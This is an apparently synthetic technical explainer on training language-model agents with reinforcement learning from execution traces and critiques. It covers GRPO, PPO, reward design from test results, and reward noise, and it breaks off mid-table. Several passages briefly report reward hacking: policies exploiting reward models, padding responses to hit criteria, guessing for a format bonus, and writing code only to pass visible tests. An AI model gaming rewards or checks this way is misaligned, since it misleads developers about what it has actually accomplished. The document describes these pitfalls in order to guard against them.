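# Training language-model agents with reinforcement learning from execution trajectories and written critiques

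## What does it mean to train an agent on trajectories and critiques?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate text, software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A language-model agent is a language model placed in a loop with tools. The model generates a command, a program executes it, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Examples include coding assistants that edit a repository and run its tests, and systems that search the web or place orders in an online shop.

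Developers first train a language model to predict ordinary text, and then usually to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent is trained on the record of what it did, called a trajectory, sometimes with written comments on that record, called critiques. Both can be used to change the weights, but in quite different ways.

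### The agent loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models after pretraining, gives the tool-calling loop in about ten lines of code. A program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. If the reply contains no tool call, the program returns the reply and stops. Otherwise it runs each call, appends the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.

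A *turn* is one complete output of the agent together with the environment's reply. A *trajectory* is the whole record of one attempt, from the instruction to the last turn, and a *rollout* is the process of having the model produce a trajectory for training. An *execution trace* is what the environment reports when an action runs (test results, error messages, changed files). A *critique* is a natural-language comment on what was right or wrong in a trajectory or a turn, and a *critic* is a language model that writes critiques. Many papers instead use "critic" for a network that predicts future reward, but *value model* is a less confusing name for that network.

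Suppose a coding agent has to repair a date parser, a function that turns text such as "3 May 2026" into a date. Its attempt takes six turns:

1. It reads the issue that a user filed.
2. It runs the tests and gets an error.
3. It edits the parser, and the edit breaks the handling of empty input.
4. It runs one test, which passes.
5. It updates the changelog.
6. It submits.

Hidden tests then run and fail, so the reward is 0. A second attempt is identical until turn 3, when the agent makes a correct edit, and it earns a reward of 1. These are *outcome rewards*, numbers given to a whole trajectory when it ends, whereas a *turn-level reward* is given to a single turn.

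Six turns is short for an agent task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods distribute reward over an attempt, puts typical tasks at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-repair setup in which attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Some of those tokens are tool outputs, which the agent did not write. Lambert notes that training code typically masks them, so that only the text the model generated, including tool calls, counts as a training target. The error message in turn 2 influences the edit in turn 3, but the agent is not trained to produce that message.

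### What the agent cannot see

When a model answers a single question, the state at any moment is just the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each new token produces the next state. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats ordinary training on human preferences as a degenerate decision problem, in which the model receives one prompt, gives one response and gets one score before the episode ends.

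An agent task is formally a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning that the environment has a state and the agent sees only part of it. At turn $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$ and emits an observation $o_t$. The agent chooses an action $a_t$ based on the history $h_t$, which contains every observation up to and including $o_t$ and every action before turn $t$. The environment then moves to a new state that depends on $s_t$, $a_t$ and possibly chance. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of WebShop, a simulated online shop. The observation is the current web page together with the shopping instruction. The action is a line of text such as a search or a click on "buy now", and the shop returns the next page, a reward and a signal for whether the episode has ended. An action here is a whole message. *Agent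 Lightning* (2025), which describes a training framework, defines it as the entire token sequence from one call of the model, and defines the model's input as the part of the state that the model can see or needs for its decision.

In the date-parser task, the state includes the hidden tests and files the agent never opened. After turn 4, the agent has an accurate report that one test passed, but the report doesn't indicate whether empty input will be tested. The hidden tests are an example of *privileged information*, which is available to the trainer but not to the agent during the task.

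*Credit assignment*, working out which tokens or turns caused the outcome, is therefore a problem on two levels. According to Zhang, one has to find the critical turn and then the tokens that mattered within it.

### From a reward to a weight update

In training, the model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible next token or action a probability. We write it as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The aim is to raise $J(\theta)$, the average reward $R(\tau)$ over the trajectories $\tau$ that the policy produces. This is difficult because the reward comes from a test runner, whose output can't be differentiated with respect to the weights.

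The policy gradient gets round this. The probability of a trajectory is a product: the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each response. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Differentiating the sum with respect to $\theta$ removes every environment term, because the way a compiler or a web page responds to a given action does not depend on the weights. In Lambert's derivation only the policy's own terms survive:

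$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_t R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make action $a_t$ more probable, and the reward sets how far to move them. In practice, the trainer samples some trajectories, computes the sum for each and averages the results.

With rewards of 1 and 0, this formula raises the probability of every token in a successful attempt and ignores failed attempts. It is also noisy, since a few lucky or unlucky rollouts can dominate the average. The standard remedy is to subtract a *baseline* from the reward, a number $b$ that does not depend on the action taken. This often reduces the noise a great deal without changing the average gradient. The probabilities of all possible actions sum to one, so a constant weight on every action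 adds zero to the gradient when averaged over the policy's own choices.

Reward minus baseline is an estimate of the *advantage*, which is how much better an action did than the policy's average from the same point. One way to get the baseline is to train a value model that predicts, from the history so far, the reward still to come. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning, needs no such model. It runs the policy $G$ times on the same task and compares the attempts with one another:

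$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the $G$ rewards, and every token of attempt $i$ receives the same $\hat{A}_i$. A common variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), uses $R_i - \mu$ without dividing by $\sigma$.

If four attempts at the date parser earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25. Without the division, the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed attempt has $0 - 0.25 = -0.25$. In the six-turn failure, that $-0.25$ applies to every token the agent wrote, including the bad edit in turn 3, the harmless changelog entry, and turn 2, where the agent sensibly ran the tests and found the error. The failed attempt therefore pushes the policy away from a useful step. The successful attempt contains the same turn 2, word for word, and its tokens get $+0.75$ there.

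Whether the net push on turn 2 is positive or negative depends on how many of the four attempts included it. If all four had opened with the same two turns, and the code weighted all tokens equally, the pushes would cancel exactly ($0.75 - 3 \times 0.25 = 0$), as they should for turns that made no difference within the group. Sampled attempts seldom match this closely, and such matches become less likely as trajectories get longer.

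Dividing by $\sigma$ leaves the advantage uniform across each attempt. For these rewards $\sigma$ is about 0.43, so the advantages become 1.73 and $-0.58$. The division does change how much each task counts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards a GRPO update on one task equals $\sigma$ times a contrast, the average gradient direction of the successes minus that of the failures. $\sigma$ is largest when the group splits evenly between successes and failures, and zero when all attempts have the same result. If an agent repairs the parser a quarter of the time, about 32% of its groups of four will be unanimous, nearly always all failures, and yield no update. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups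 of eight.

Without the division, the multiplier is $\sigma^2$, which shrinks faster as the attempts in a group get closer to all succeeding or all failing. The original formula therefore gives relatively more weight to tasks that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves. Lambert describes this as a bias with a possible benefit, because a hard task on which one attempt succeeds may be the one worth learning from.

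Two other algorithms matter for agents, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of rollouts. It stops pushing a token's probability once that probability has moved a set distance in the desired direction from its value when the rollout was generated. PPO normally computes advantages with a value model, so different tokens in one attempt can receive different advantages. GRPO keeps this limit but drops the value model. DPO trains on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model, and needs no separate model to score outputs.

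### The pipeline behind RLHF

These methods reached language models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers built for tasks that no test suite could check, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a good summary. OpenAI used the classic recipe to train InstructGPT and reused its methods for ChatGPT. Lambert describes InstructGPT's three steps. First, the model learns to imitate roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Next, people compare alternative answers to 33,000 prompts, and a *reward model* learns from their choices. Finally, the policy answers 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO uses the scores to update the policy.

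A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x, y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. To fit it, developers need a link between scores and human choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. If the first answer scores one point higher, this probability is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of each choice's probability. Only differences in score enter the formula, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning on its own, unlike a passed test.

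In the last step the policy does not simply maximise the score. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this step and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from it. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. A policy that optimises hard against it can end up with answers that score well and that people dislike, a case of *reward hacking*. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to home. Lambert reports that these penalties have become less common as developers moved to rewards from tests and answer checkers, and that many of them now switch the penalty off.

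RLHF also gives one number to a whole output, but in agent training the output is often much longer. Zhang puts a typical RLHF response at about 500 tokens and many agent trajectories at more than 100,000.

### Where the words of a critique go

A reviewer might read the failed attempt and write, "The edit in turn 3 takes the first character without checking for an empty string." The effect of this critique depends on when it is used. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of feedback in natural language, mainly distinguishes text that a model reads while it works, which leaves its weights unchanged, from text used in training, which changes the weights and therefore all the model's later behaviour. Training methods also differ in whether they keep the text or reduce it to a number.

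*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is the standard example of feedback that a model reads but does not retain. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the trajectory, and a self-reflection model uses both the trajectory and the score to write a short account of what went wrong. The account goes into a memory, usually capped at one to three entries, which the actor reads before trying again. In AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, one version used a crude rule that triggered a reflection when the agent had repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or had taken more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts with reflections, but stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds without them. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, the system scored 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4.

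Those scores are now dated, but one of the comparisons is still informative. On questions that require reasoning over long passages, Shinn and colleagues gave one version of the agent its previous trajectory to reread, and gave another version both the trajectory and a written reflection. The version with the reflection scored 8 percentage points higher, so the written diagnosis helped more than the trajectory alone.

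Reflexion is described as "verbal reinforcement learning", but it does not change the model's weights. If its memory is cleared, the agent is back where it started, and the reported gains come from repeated attempts at the same tasks. Shinn and colleagues also concede that the method depends on how well the model can evaluate itself and does not guarantee success.

Turning the text into a number makes it usable for training straight away. A critic might read the failed attempt and give it 0.2 out of 1, and that score can replace $R(\tau)$ in the formulas above without any other change. But the score leaves out details such as "turn 3" and "empty string", so the weight update can't use them. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a pass-or-fail reward or a preference label contains one bit of information per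 rollout. A graded score contains a little more, but it still doesn't show where the mistake is.

The newest group of methods uses the text of the feedback directly. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, the policy makes an attempt, and then the same model, with the feedback added to its prompt, recomputes the probability of each token in that attempt. Training moves the policy towards these revised probabilities, a process called *self-distillation*. In the date-parser example, the model with feedback would ideally lower the probability of the faulty tokens in turn 3 and leave turn 2 mostly unchanged, which the uniform $-0.25$ could not do.

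Running ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations that contain critiques is not enough to teach a model to answer well without them. Song and colleagues had a model answer, receive a critique and answer again, and they rewarded both answers. The second answers improved, but the first ones barely did, because the model had learned to use a critique, which it doesn't get in ordinary use. One of their remedies is to train the model to give the revised answer in response to the original prompt, without the critique. The problem is smaller with execution traces, because an agent that can run tests still gets error messages after training, whereas a reviewer's comments usually stop when training ends.

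## How does an execution trace become a reward?

In the date-parser task, the reward comes from hidden tests. Someone writes the tests, a program runs them on the agent's work, and another program converts their output into a number. Developers' choices at each step determine which attempts count as good.

### From sandbox to number

A coding agent works in a *sandbox*, an isolated container or virtual machine that holds the repository and the software it needs. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on a service that supplies sandboxes for training, describes a common sequence. The trainer starts a sandbox from a stored image of the repository, and the agent runs commands and edits files over many turns. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts a patch (the set of changed lines), applies it in a second sandbox built from the same image, and runs the tests. The test results determine the reward for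 GRPO. Using a clean sandbox prevents background processes or packages the agent installed by hand in the first one from affecting the results.

Other trainers run the tests in the environment where the agent worked. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), which presents a framework for training tool-using agents, does this for bug fixes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a detailed recipe for training a language model after pretraining, does it for terminal tasks, where the agent's work may be a set of reorganised log files that a patch to a repository would not include.

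Tests print their results as text, in a format that varies with the programming language and testing tool. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, used a language model to write functions that parse this text into a list of passed and failed tests. The list includes *fail-to-pass* tests, which fail on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed the bug, and *pass-to-pass* tests, which pass on the original code and should still pass afterwards. Suppose the failed attempt at the date parser fixed the bug in the issue but broke the handling of empty input, which had worked before. Fail-to-pass tests alone would give that attempt a reward of 1.

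Developers can check such a test suite before training starts. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team at Alibaba builds tasks from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, and separates each fix from the tests that came with it. The tests must fail on the buggy repository and pass on the repaired one. If they don't, an agent tries to fix the test script.

Outside software engineering, the final state is often a database. In one tool-use task in *Rufus-Air*, the agent must create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks in a simulated music service. The agent's tools write to the service's database, and a verification function checks that database after the last turn. In search tasks, the final state is the submitted answer, which a language model compares with a reference answer.

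Trainers usually hide the grading tests from the agent until it stops, since an agent that can read them may write code that handles only the tested cases. Visible tests are still useful because they produce error messages that the agent can act on, and working programmers have them too. The date-parser task has both kinds. Hidden tests also give an agent a reason to write its own tests. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) counts writing tests among the things a strong software agent must do. Composer 2 is the model Cursor trained for its coding editor.

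### All-or-nothing or partial credit

Let the hidden suite for the date parser contain ten tests. Two are fail-to-pass tests for the reported bug, and eight are pass-to-pass tests, one of which covers empty input. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if all ten pass and 0 otherwise. The alternative here is the share of tests passed, which *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses for programming problems. Four attempts then score as follows, with the advantage computed as reward minus group mean:

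| Attempt | Tests passed | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Share-of-tests reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct edit | 10 | 1 | +0.75 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| Edit that breaks empty input | 9 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Another attempt with the same mistake | 9 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.9 | 0 |
| No edit at all | 8 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

Partial credit ranks a nearly correct fix above no fix. But an agent that does nothing earns 0.8, because eight tests passed before it started. The faulty edit has an advantage of zero, so training doesn't discourage it. A designer could instead count only the fail-to-pass tests and give no reward unless the others still pass, in which case the faulty edit would again earn 0.

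GRPO's division by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in partial credit. In the right-hand columns, $\sigma$ is about 0.07, so the division turns advantages of $\pm 0.1$ into $\pm 1.41$. *Rufus-Air* shows that in a group of 16, a single success gets an advantage of 3.75 whether it beats the other attempts by 1.0 or by 0.1. If a judge assigns the partial credit, its small inconsistencies then count as much as a real solution. *Rufus-Air* also compares two training runs on search tasks that differ only in this division. The run without it scored from 55.8 to 64.8 on held-out questions, against 49.7 to 58.7 for the run with it, and led at every matched evaluation.

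All-or-nothing rewards avoid giving nearly full credit to code with a serious bug, such as a parser that crashes on empty input. They are also easy to audit. On hard tasks, however, every attempt in a group may fail, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. Larger groups make this less likely. If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, about 81% of groups of four will contain only failures, compared with about 4% of groups of 64. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports agent training with 64 rollouts for each of 16 tasks in a batch, with rewards from compilation and unit tests. Because groups this large take a lot of computing, developers also discard tasks that the current policy always or never solves.

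More criteria don't always give a better reward signal. When training a model to follow instructions, *Rufus-Air* added around ten optional criteria per instruction to the necessary ones. The model began to write long, redundant responses that covered as many criteria as possible, and *Rufus-Air* went back to using only the necessary criteria.

### Checks during the attempt

A trainer can also reward partial progress if a program can verify it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Kaggle data-science competitions. The agent writes a program that loads data, trains a predictor and saves its predictions to a file. If the final score is the only reward, a program that crashes while saving its predictions gets the same reward as one that can't load the data.

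Yang and colleagues had a second, frozen copy of the model insert print statements into the agent's program to mark steps such as "loaded data". They did not let the agent insert the markers itself, since it could then have printed "loaded data" without loading anything. A failed program got −10 plus 0.1 for each marker that appeared in its output, so one that reached five markers and then crashed would get −9.5. A valid submission got its competition score, generally between −1 and 1. The markers rank failed programs, but these still score well below programs that work.

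On three competitions, average scores, excluding the partial credit, rose faster and levelled off sooner when training used the markers. Runs that never produced a valid program were more frequent without them. This is modest evidence because it comes from three tasks and a small model. Each attempt was also a single generation, so the checks measured progress within one run of a program, not across a sequence of turns. In the date-parser task, the closest equivalent would be to run the tests on a copy of the repository after turn 3.

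*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), by the Chinese developer MiniMax, describes turn-level rewards in a much larger system, with trajectories of up to 192,000 tokens and thousands of actions. The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{process}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{speed}} + r_t^{\text{perf}},$$

where the last term measures success at the task and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the other two. The process term penalises malformed tool calls and switching between languages, and rewards well-structured reasoning. MiniMax credits each action only with rewards from that point on, so a malformed call in turn 3 does not count against turn 5. A parser can detect a malformed call with near certainty. Whether reasoning is well structured is much more a matter of judgement.

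### Penalties for length and failed calls

The speed term in MiniMax's formula compares the time an attempt took with a reference time. If two agents reach the same result, but one runs five searches in sequence and the other runs them in parallel, the second gets a higher reward.

Speed can affect training even when it isn't part of the reward. Many systems run attempts in parallel and update the model as results come in. Such a system collects fast attempts more often than slow ones, which may also hit a time limit. In one text-classification task, Yang and colleagues found that the agent settled on a simple logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower methods scored higher. Multiplying each update by the attempt's running time offsets this imbalance. With this correction, the agent found slower, better methods, though its average running time still tended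 to fall.

Composer 2's reward covers correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles. It also includes a length penalty:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ is a weighted sum of tokens, tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. The slope is $(1+kx)^{-q}$, so with positive $k$ and $q$ each extra unit of effort adds a smaller penalty than the one before. With the illustrative values $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, going from 0 to 3 units adds a penalty of 2.0, while going from 99 to 102 adds about 0.3. A detour is therefore penalized more in a one-line fix than in a task that takes hundreds of tool calls. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the model learned to make several tool calls in parallel.

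Cursor also omits the division by the standard deviation. When every attempt in a group is correct, only small differences in length or style remain, and the division would inflate them.

Composer 2 also loses reward for bad habits, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. Some habits appeared only during training, when the model began to write long chains of thought into code comments or do everything through the terminal. The team occasionally added behaviour rewards in response.

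For search tasks, *Rufus-Air* multiplies the reward by a factor that falls towards 0.5 as the share of malformed tool calls rises. An attempt that uses up its budget without giving an answer gets −0.1. An attempt needs at least two successful tool calls to get a positive reward, a rule meant to stop the model from answering from memory. *Rufus-Air* also gave a bonus for correctly formatted answers at first, but dropped it when the policy learned to get it by guessing.

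### Where the tasks come from

These rewards need a large supply of tasks with reliable checks. Z.ai built more than 10,000 software environments from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages, along with thousands of terminal tasks. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a system with more than 20,000 stored repository images. An agent has up to 200 turns to fix an issue, and tests must go from failing to passing. MiniMax varies the check with the type of task. Bug fixes must pass both fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, and new features must pass newly added tests. For performance work, MiniMax looks for tests that show a stable and significant difference in speed. In some of its other tasks, the agent must write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code.

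Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes another way to make tasks, feature deletion. An agent takes a working codebase with many tests and removes one feature while keeping the rest working. The training task is to reimplement that feature, and the original tests supply the reward. This method doesn't require bug reports, and the deleted code proves that a solution exists. Cursor needed harder tasks because its model had begun to solve most of the training problems. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. Deleted features sometimes left traces in the codebase that the model could use to reconstruct the missing code, so these tasks need careful cleaning.

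The three agent stages of *Rufus-Air* show how reward and task length vary within a single model's training:

| Stage | Training tasks | Length of an attempt | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | about 2,000 | average rose from about 14,000 to 16,500 tokens | 1 if the database meets the task's criteria, otherwise 0 |
| Coding | about 4,000 | tens to hundreds of tool calls | 1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0 |
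| Search | about 2,200 | up to 100 tool calls and 128,000 tokens | judge's score from 0 to 1, with the adjustments above |

The task counts are small because the developers filtered heavily. They began the search stage with 36,614 candidate questions and removed those the model could answer without tools, which were roughly a quarter of the total. The model then attempted each remaining question eight times. It solved 31.4% of them every time and failed every attempt on 15.5%. The final set contains only questions that it solved one to three times.

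The coding stage used a lot of compute and raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, only from 65.6% to 67.8%. The score fell back to 65.6% after the later stages. The developers stopped the coding stage when their computing budget ran out, so the result is weak evidence of what the reward could achieve with longer training.

### What a zero leaves out

If a test run ends in "ZeroDivisionError, line 73", the trace gives the type of error and its location. Once the trainer reduces the trace to 0, the attempt has the same reward as one in which the agent never opened the right file. The error message is still part of the trajectory if the error occurred while the agent was working, and the agent can respond to it in the next turn. The trajectory doesn't contain the message if the error occurred in the hidden tests after the last turn.

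Errors that the agent recovers from affect the final reward even less. Cursor gives the example of an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, and then makes hundreds of valid calls. Because the mistake hardly changes the reward, Composer 2.5's training adds written hints at such points.

A language model can also read the trace and the code, and distinguish between attempts that get the same test score. In reinforcement learning for software agents, *SWE-RM* (2025) adds a score from a model that judges each coding attempt without running it. For applications built from scratch, MiniMax has a verifier agent start the program, click through its main functions and assess its appearance. An application that doesn't start fails immediately. MiniMax uses this verifier to choose which trajectories the model imitates before reinforcement learning begins.

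The Qwen Team describes a trade-off between how much of the user's intent a reward captures and how hard the reward is to exploit. Tests are easy to run and hard to fool, but they capture only a small part of what the user wanted. A model that judges the work captures more of it but is easier for a stronger agent to exploit. Human experts do well on both counts, but there are too few of them to grade millions of attempts.

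### Noise in the reward

Tests can give wrong rewards even when the agent doesn't try to exploit them. They can pass a wrong solution (a false positive) or fail a correct one (a false negative). *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models both errors as random flips of a reward that is either 0 or 1. If correct attempts fail with probability $f_n$ and wrong ones pass with probability $f_p$, their average rewards are $1 - f_n$ and $f_p$, and the gap between them is $1 - f_n - f_p$. With both rates at 10%, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8. As long as the two rates add up to less than 1, correct attempts still earn more on average, so this noise slows learning but doesn't reverse it.

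*Flaky* tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, come close to this model. For example, a date-parser test that relies on the computer's clock might fail only when it runs around midnight. Weak tests, by contrast, make the same error every time. If the suite contains no test for empty input, the faulty edit in turn 3 always earns a reward of 1. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that such errors don't average out over more rollouts, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests each time. Experiments with random flips, such as the controlled experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, therefore can't settle how much weak tests matter. That paper notes that random flips do not model persistent blind spots.

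Tests can also require things the task description never mentions. The Qwen Team found instructions of only a few words, instructions that referred to private Slack discussions, and tests that expected a typo in the output. It built a judge that explores the repository and checks whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. Compared with human labels, the judge's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was above 90 for clarity but at most 81 for the match between tests and instruction. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be defective, so a solve rate of zero is weak evidence that a task is hard. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two software benchmarks and left a third about the same. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar audit, with one judge for requirements that the description doesn't justify and another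 for tests that are too weak.

Sometimes the sandbox itself fails. Suppose two of four attempts at the date parser are correct, but the sandbox running one of the correct attempts crashes before grading. If the trainer records the crash as 0, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and that correct attempt gets an advantage of −0.25. *Rufus-Air* removes such attempts before computing advantages, which leaves +0.67 for the other correct attempt and −0.33 for each incorrect one. Z.ai also excludes them. If more than half of the group is valid, it repeats valid attempts to fill the gap. Otherwise, it drops the group.

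In web tasks, pages and search results also change between runs, which is a problem. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a cache that returns stored results for identical queries, mainly to save money. The cache also makes attempts easier to compare, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a stale cache can lead to rewards for outdated facts. For office work, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports using local imitations of professional software, which are easy to reset. The agent then learns how the imitation behaves, even where it differs from the real program.

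Some tasks have no executable check. A test can't determine whether a research report weighs its evidence sensibly, so Step-DeepResearch uses a judge to score each report against written criteria. MiMo-V2.6 grades professional tasks with an earlier version of the model. Such judges add noise, and *Rufus-Air* found that its judge did not always give the same answer the same score. The Qwen Team calls building a faithful verifier for long, loosely specified software projects an open problem. Its own attempt is an agent that inspects the finished codebase over several rounds. The team used this agent to select training data, which gave better results than a random sample of the same size.

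## How does PPO update an agent over many turns?

For each action in a trajectory, PPO estimates the action's advantage and limits how far one round of training may change the action's probability. A short formula sets the limit. The advantage estimate normally comes from a value model, which is the source of much of the difficulty in using PPO on agents.

### The clipped objective

Rollouts are expensive, so it makes sense to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that generated the data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, noted that further steps with the plain policy gradient often change the policy so much that they ruin it. PPO instead maximises

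$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability of action $a_t$ under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the rollout. It starts at 1 and changes as the weights are updated. $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over the actions in the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range $[1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon]$ with the nearer endpoint. A common value for $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

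Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the agent wrote it. If its advantage is positive, raising its probability increases the objective until the probability reaches 0.12. Above that, the clipped term is constant, so the token contributes no gradient. If its advantage is negative, lowering its probability increases the objective only until the probability reaches 0.08.

Taking the minimum matters when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. Suppose a token has a negative advantage, but updates aimed at other tokens have raised its probability from 0.10 to 0.15, a ratio of 1.5. The unclipped term $1.5\hat{A}_t$ is now lower than the clipped term $1.2\hat{A}_t$, so the minimum selects it, and its gradient pushes the probability back down. Clipping removes a token's gradient only when its ratio is past the limit in the favoured direction, and it doesn't guarantee that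 the ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested the formula on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and somewhat lower with 0.1 or 0.3. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, mainly because training failed badly on one task.

### Masking the environment's tokens

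The trainer receives a trajectory as one long sequence of tokens, but the objective should cover only the tokens the agent wrote. The code therefore multiplies each token's term in the objective by a mask value, which is 1 for the agent's tokens and 0 for tokens from the environment. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Turn-PPO* as the straightforward way to extend single-answer training code to many turns.

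The policy gradient contains no terms for the environment's responses. If the trainer included them, a successful attempt would make the model more likely to invent tool outputs, such as error messages. PPO's probability ratio would also have no proper meaning for the environment's tokens, since the old policy never sampled them.

### Generalized advantage estimation

Let $V(h_t)$ be the value model's prediction from history $h_t$. The model learns by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. In the date-parser task, an accurate prediction of $V(h_3) = 0.45$ means that about 45% of attempts with that history succeed.

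The simplest way to judge an action is to compare the prediction before it with the prediction after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward received at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. This estimate relies entirely on the value model for rewards after step $t$. A two-step estimate also includes the actual reward at step $t+1$. It equals $\delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 V(h_{t+2}) - V(h_t)$, because the $V(h_{t+1})$ terms cancel. As the number of steps $k$ increases, more of the estimate comes from actual rewards and less from predictions.

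Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, averaged all of these estimates, giving the $k$-step one a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$. The term $\delta_{t+l}$ occurs in every estimate with more than $l$ steps, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. The average is therefore

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l} = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1}$$

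The second form is convenient in practice, since a program can start at the last turn and work backwards. In the failed date-parser attempt, the final reward is 0. Treating each turn as one action, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the advantages are as follows:

| Turn | Value before the turn | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.9$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the issue | 0.30 | +0.05 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
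| 2. Runs the tests, gets an error | 0.35 | +0.10 | −0.28 | −0.35 |
| 3. Makes the faulty edit | 0.45 | −0.30 | −0.42 | −0.45 |
| 4. Runs one test, which passes | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
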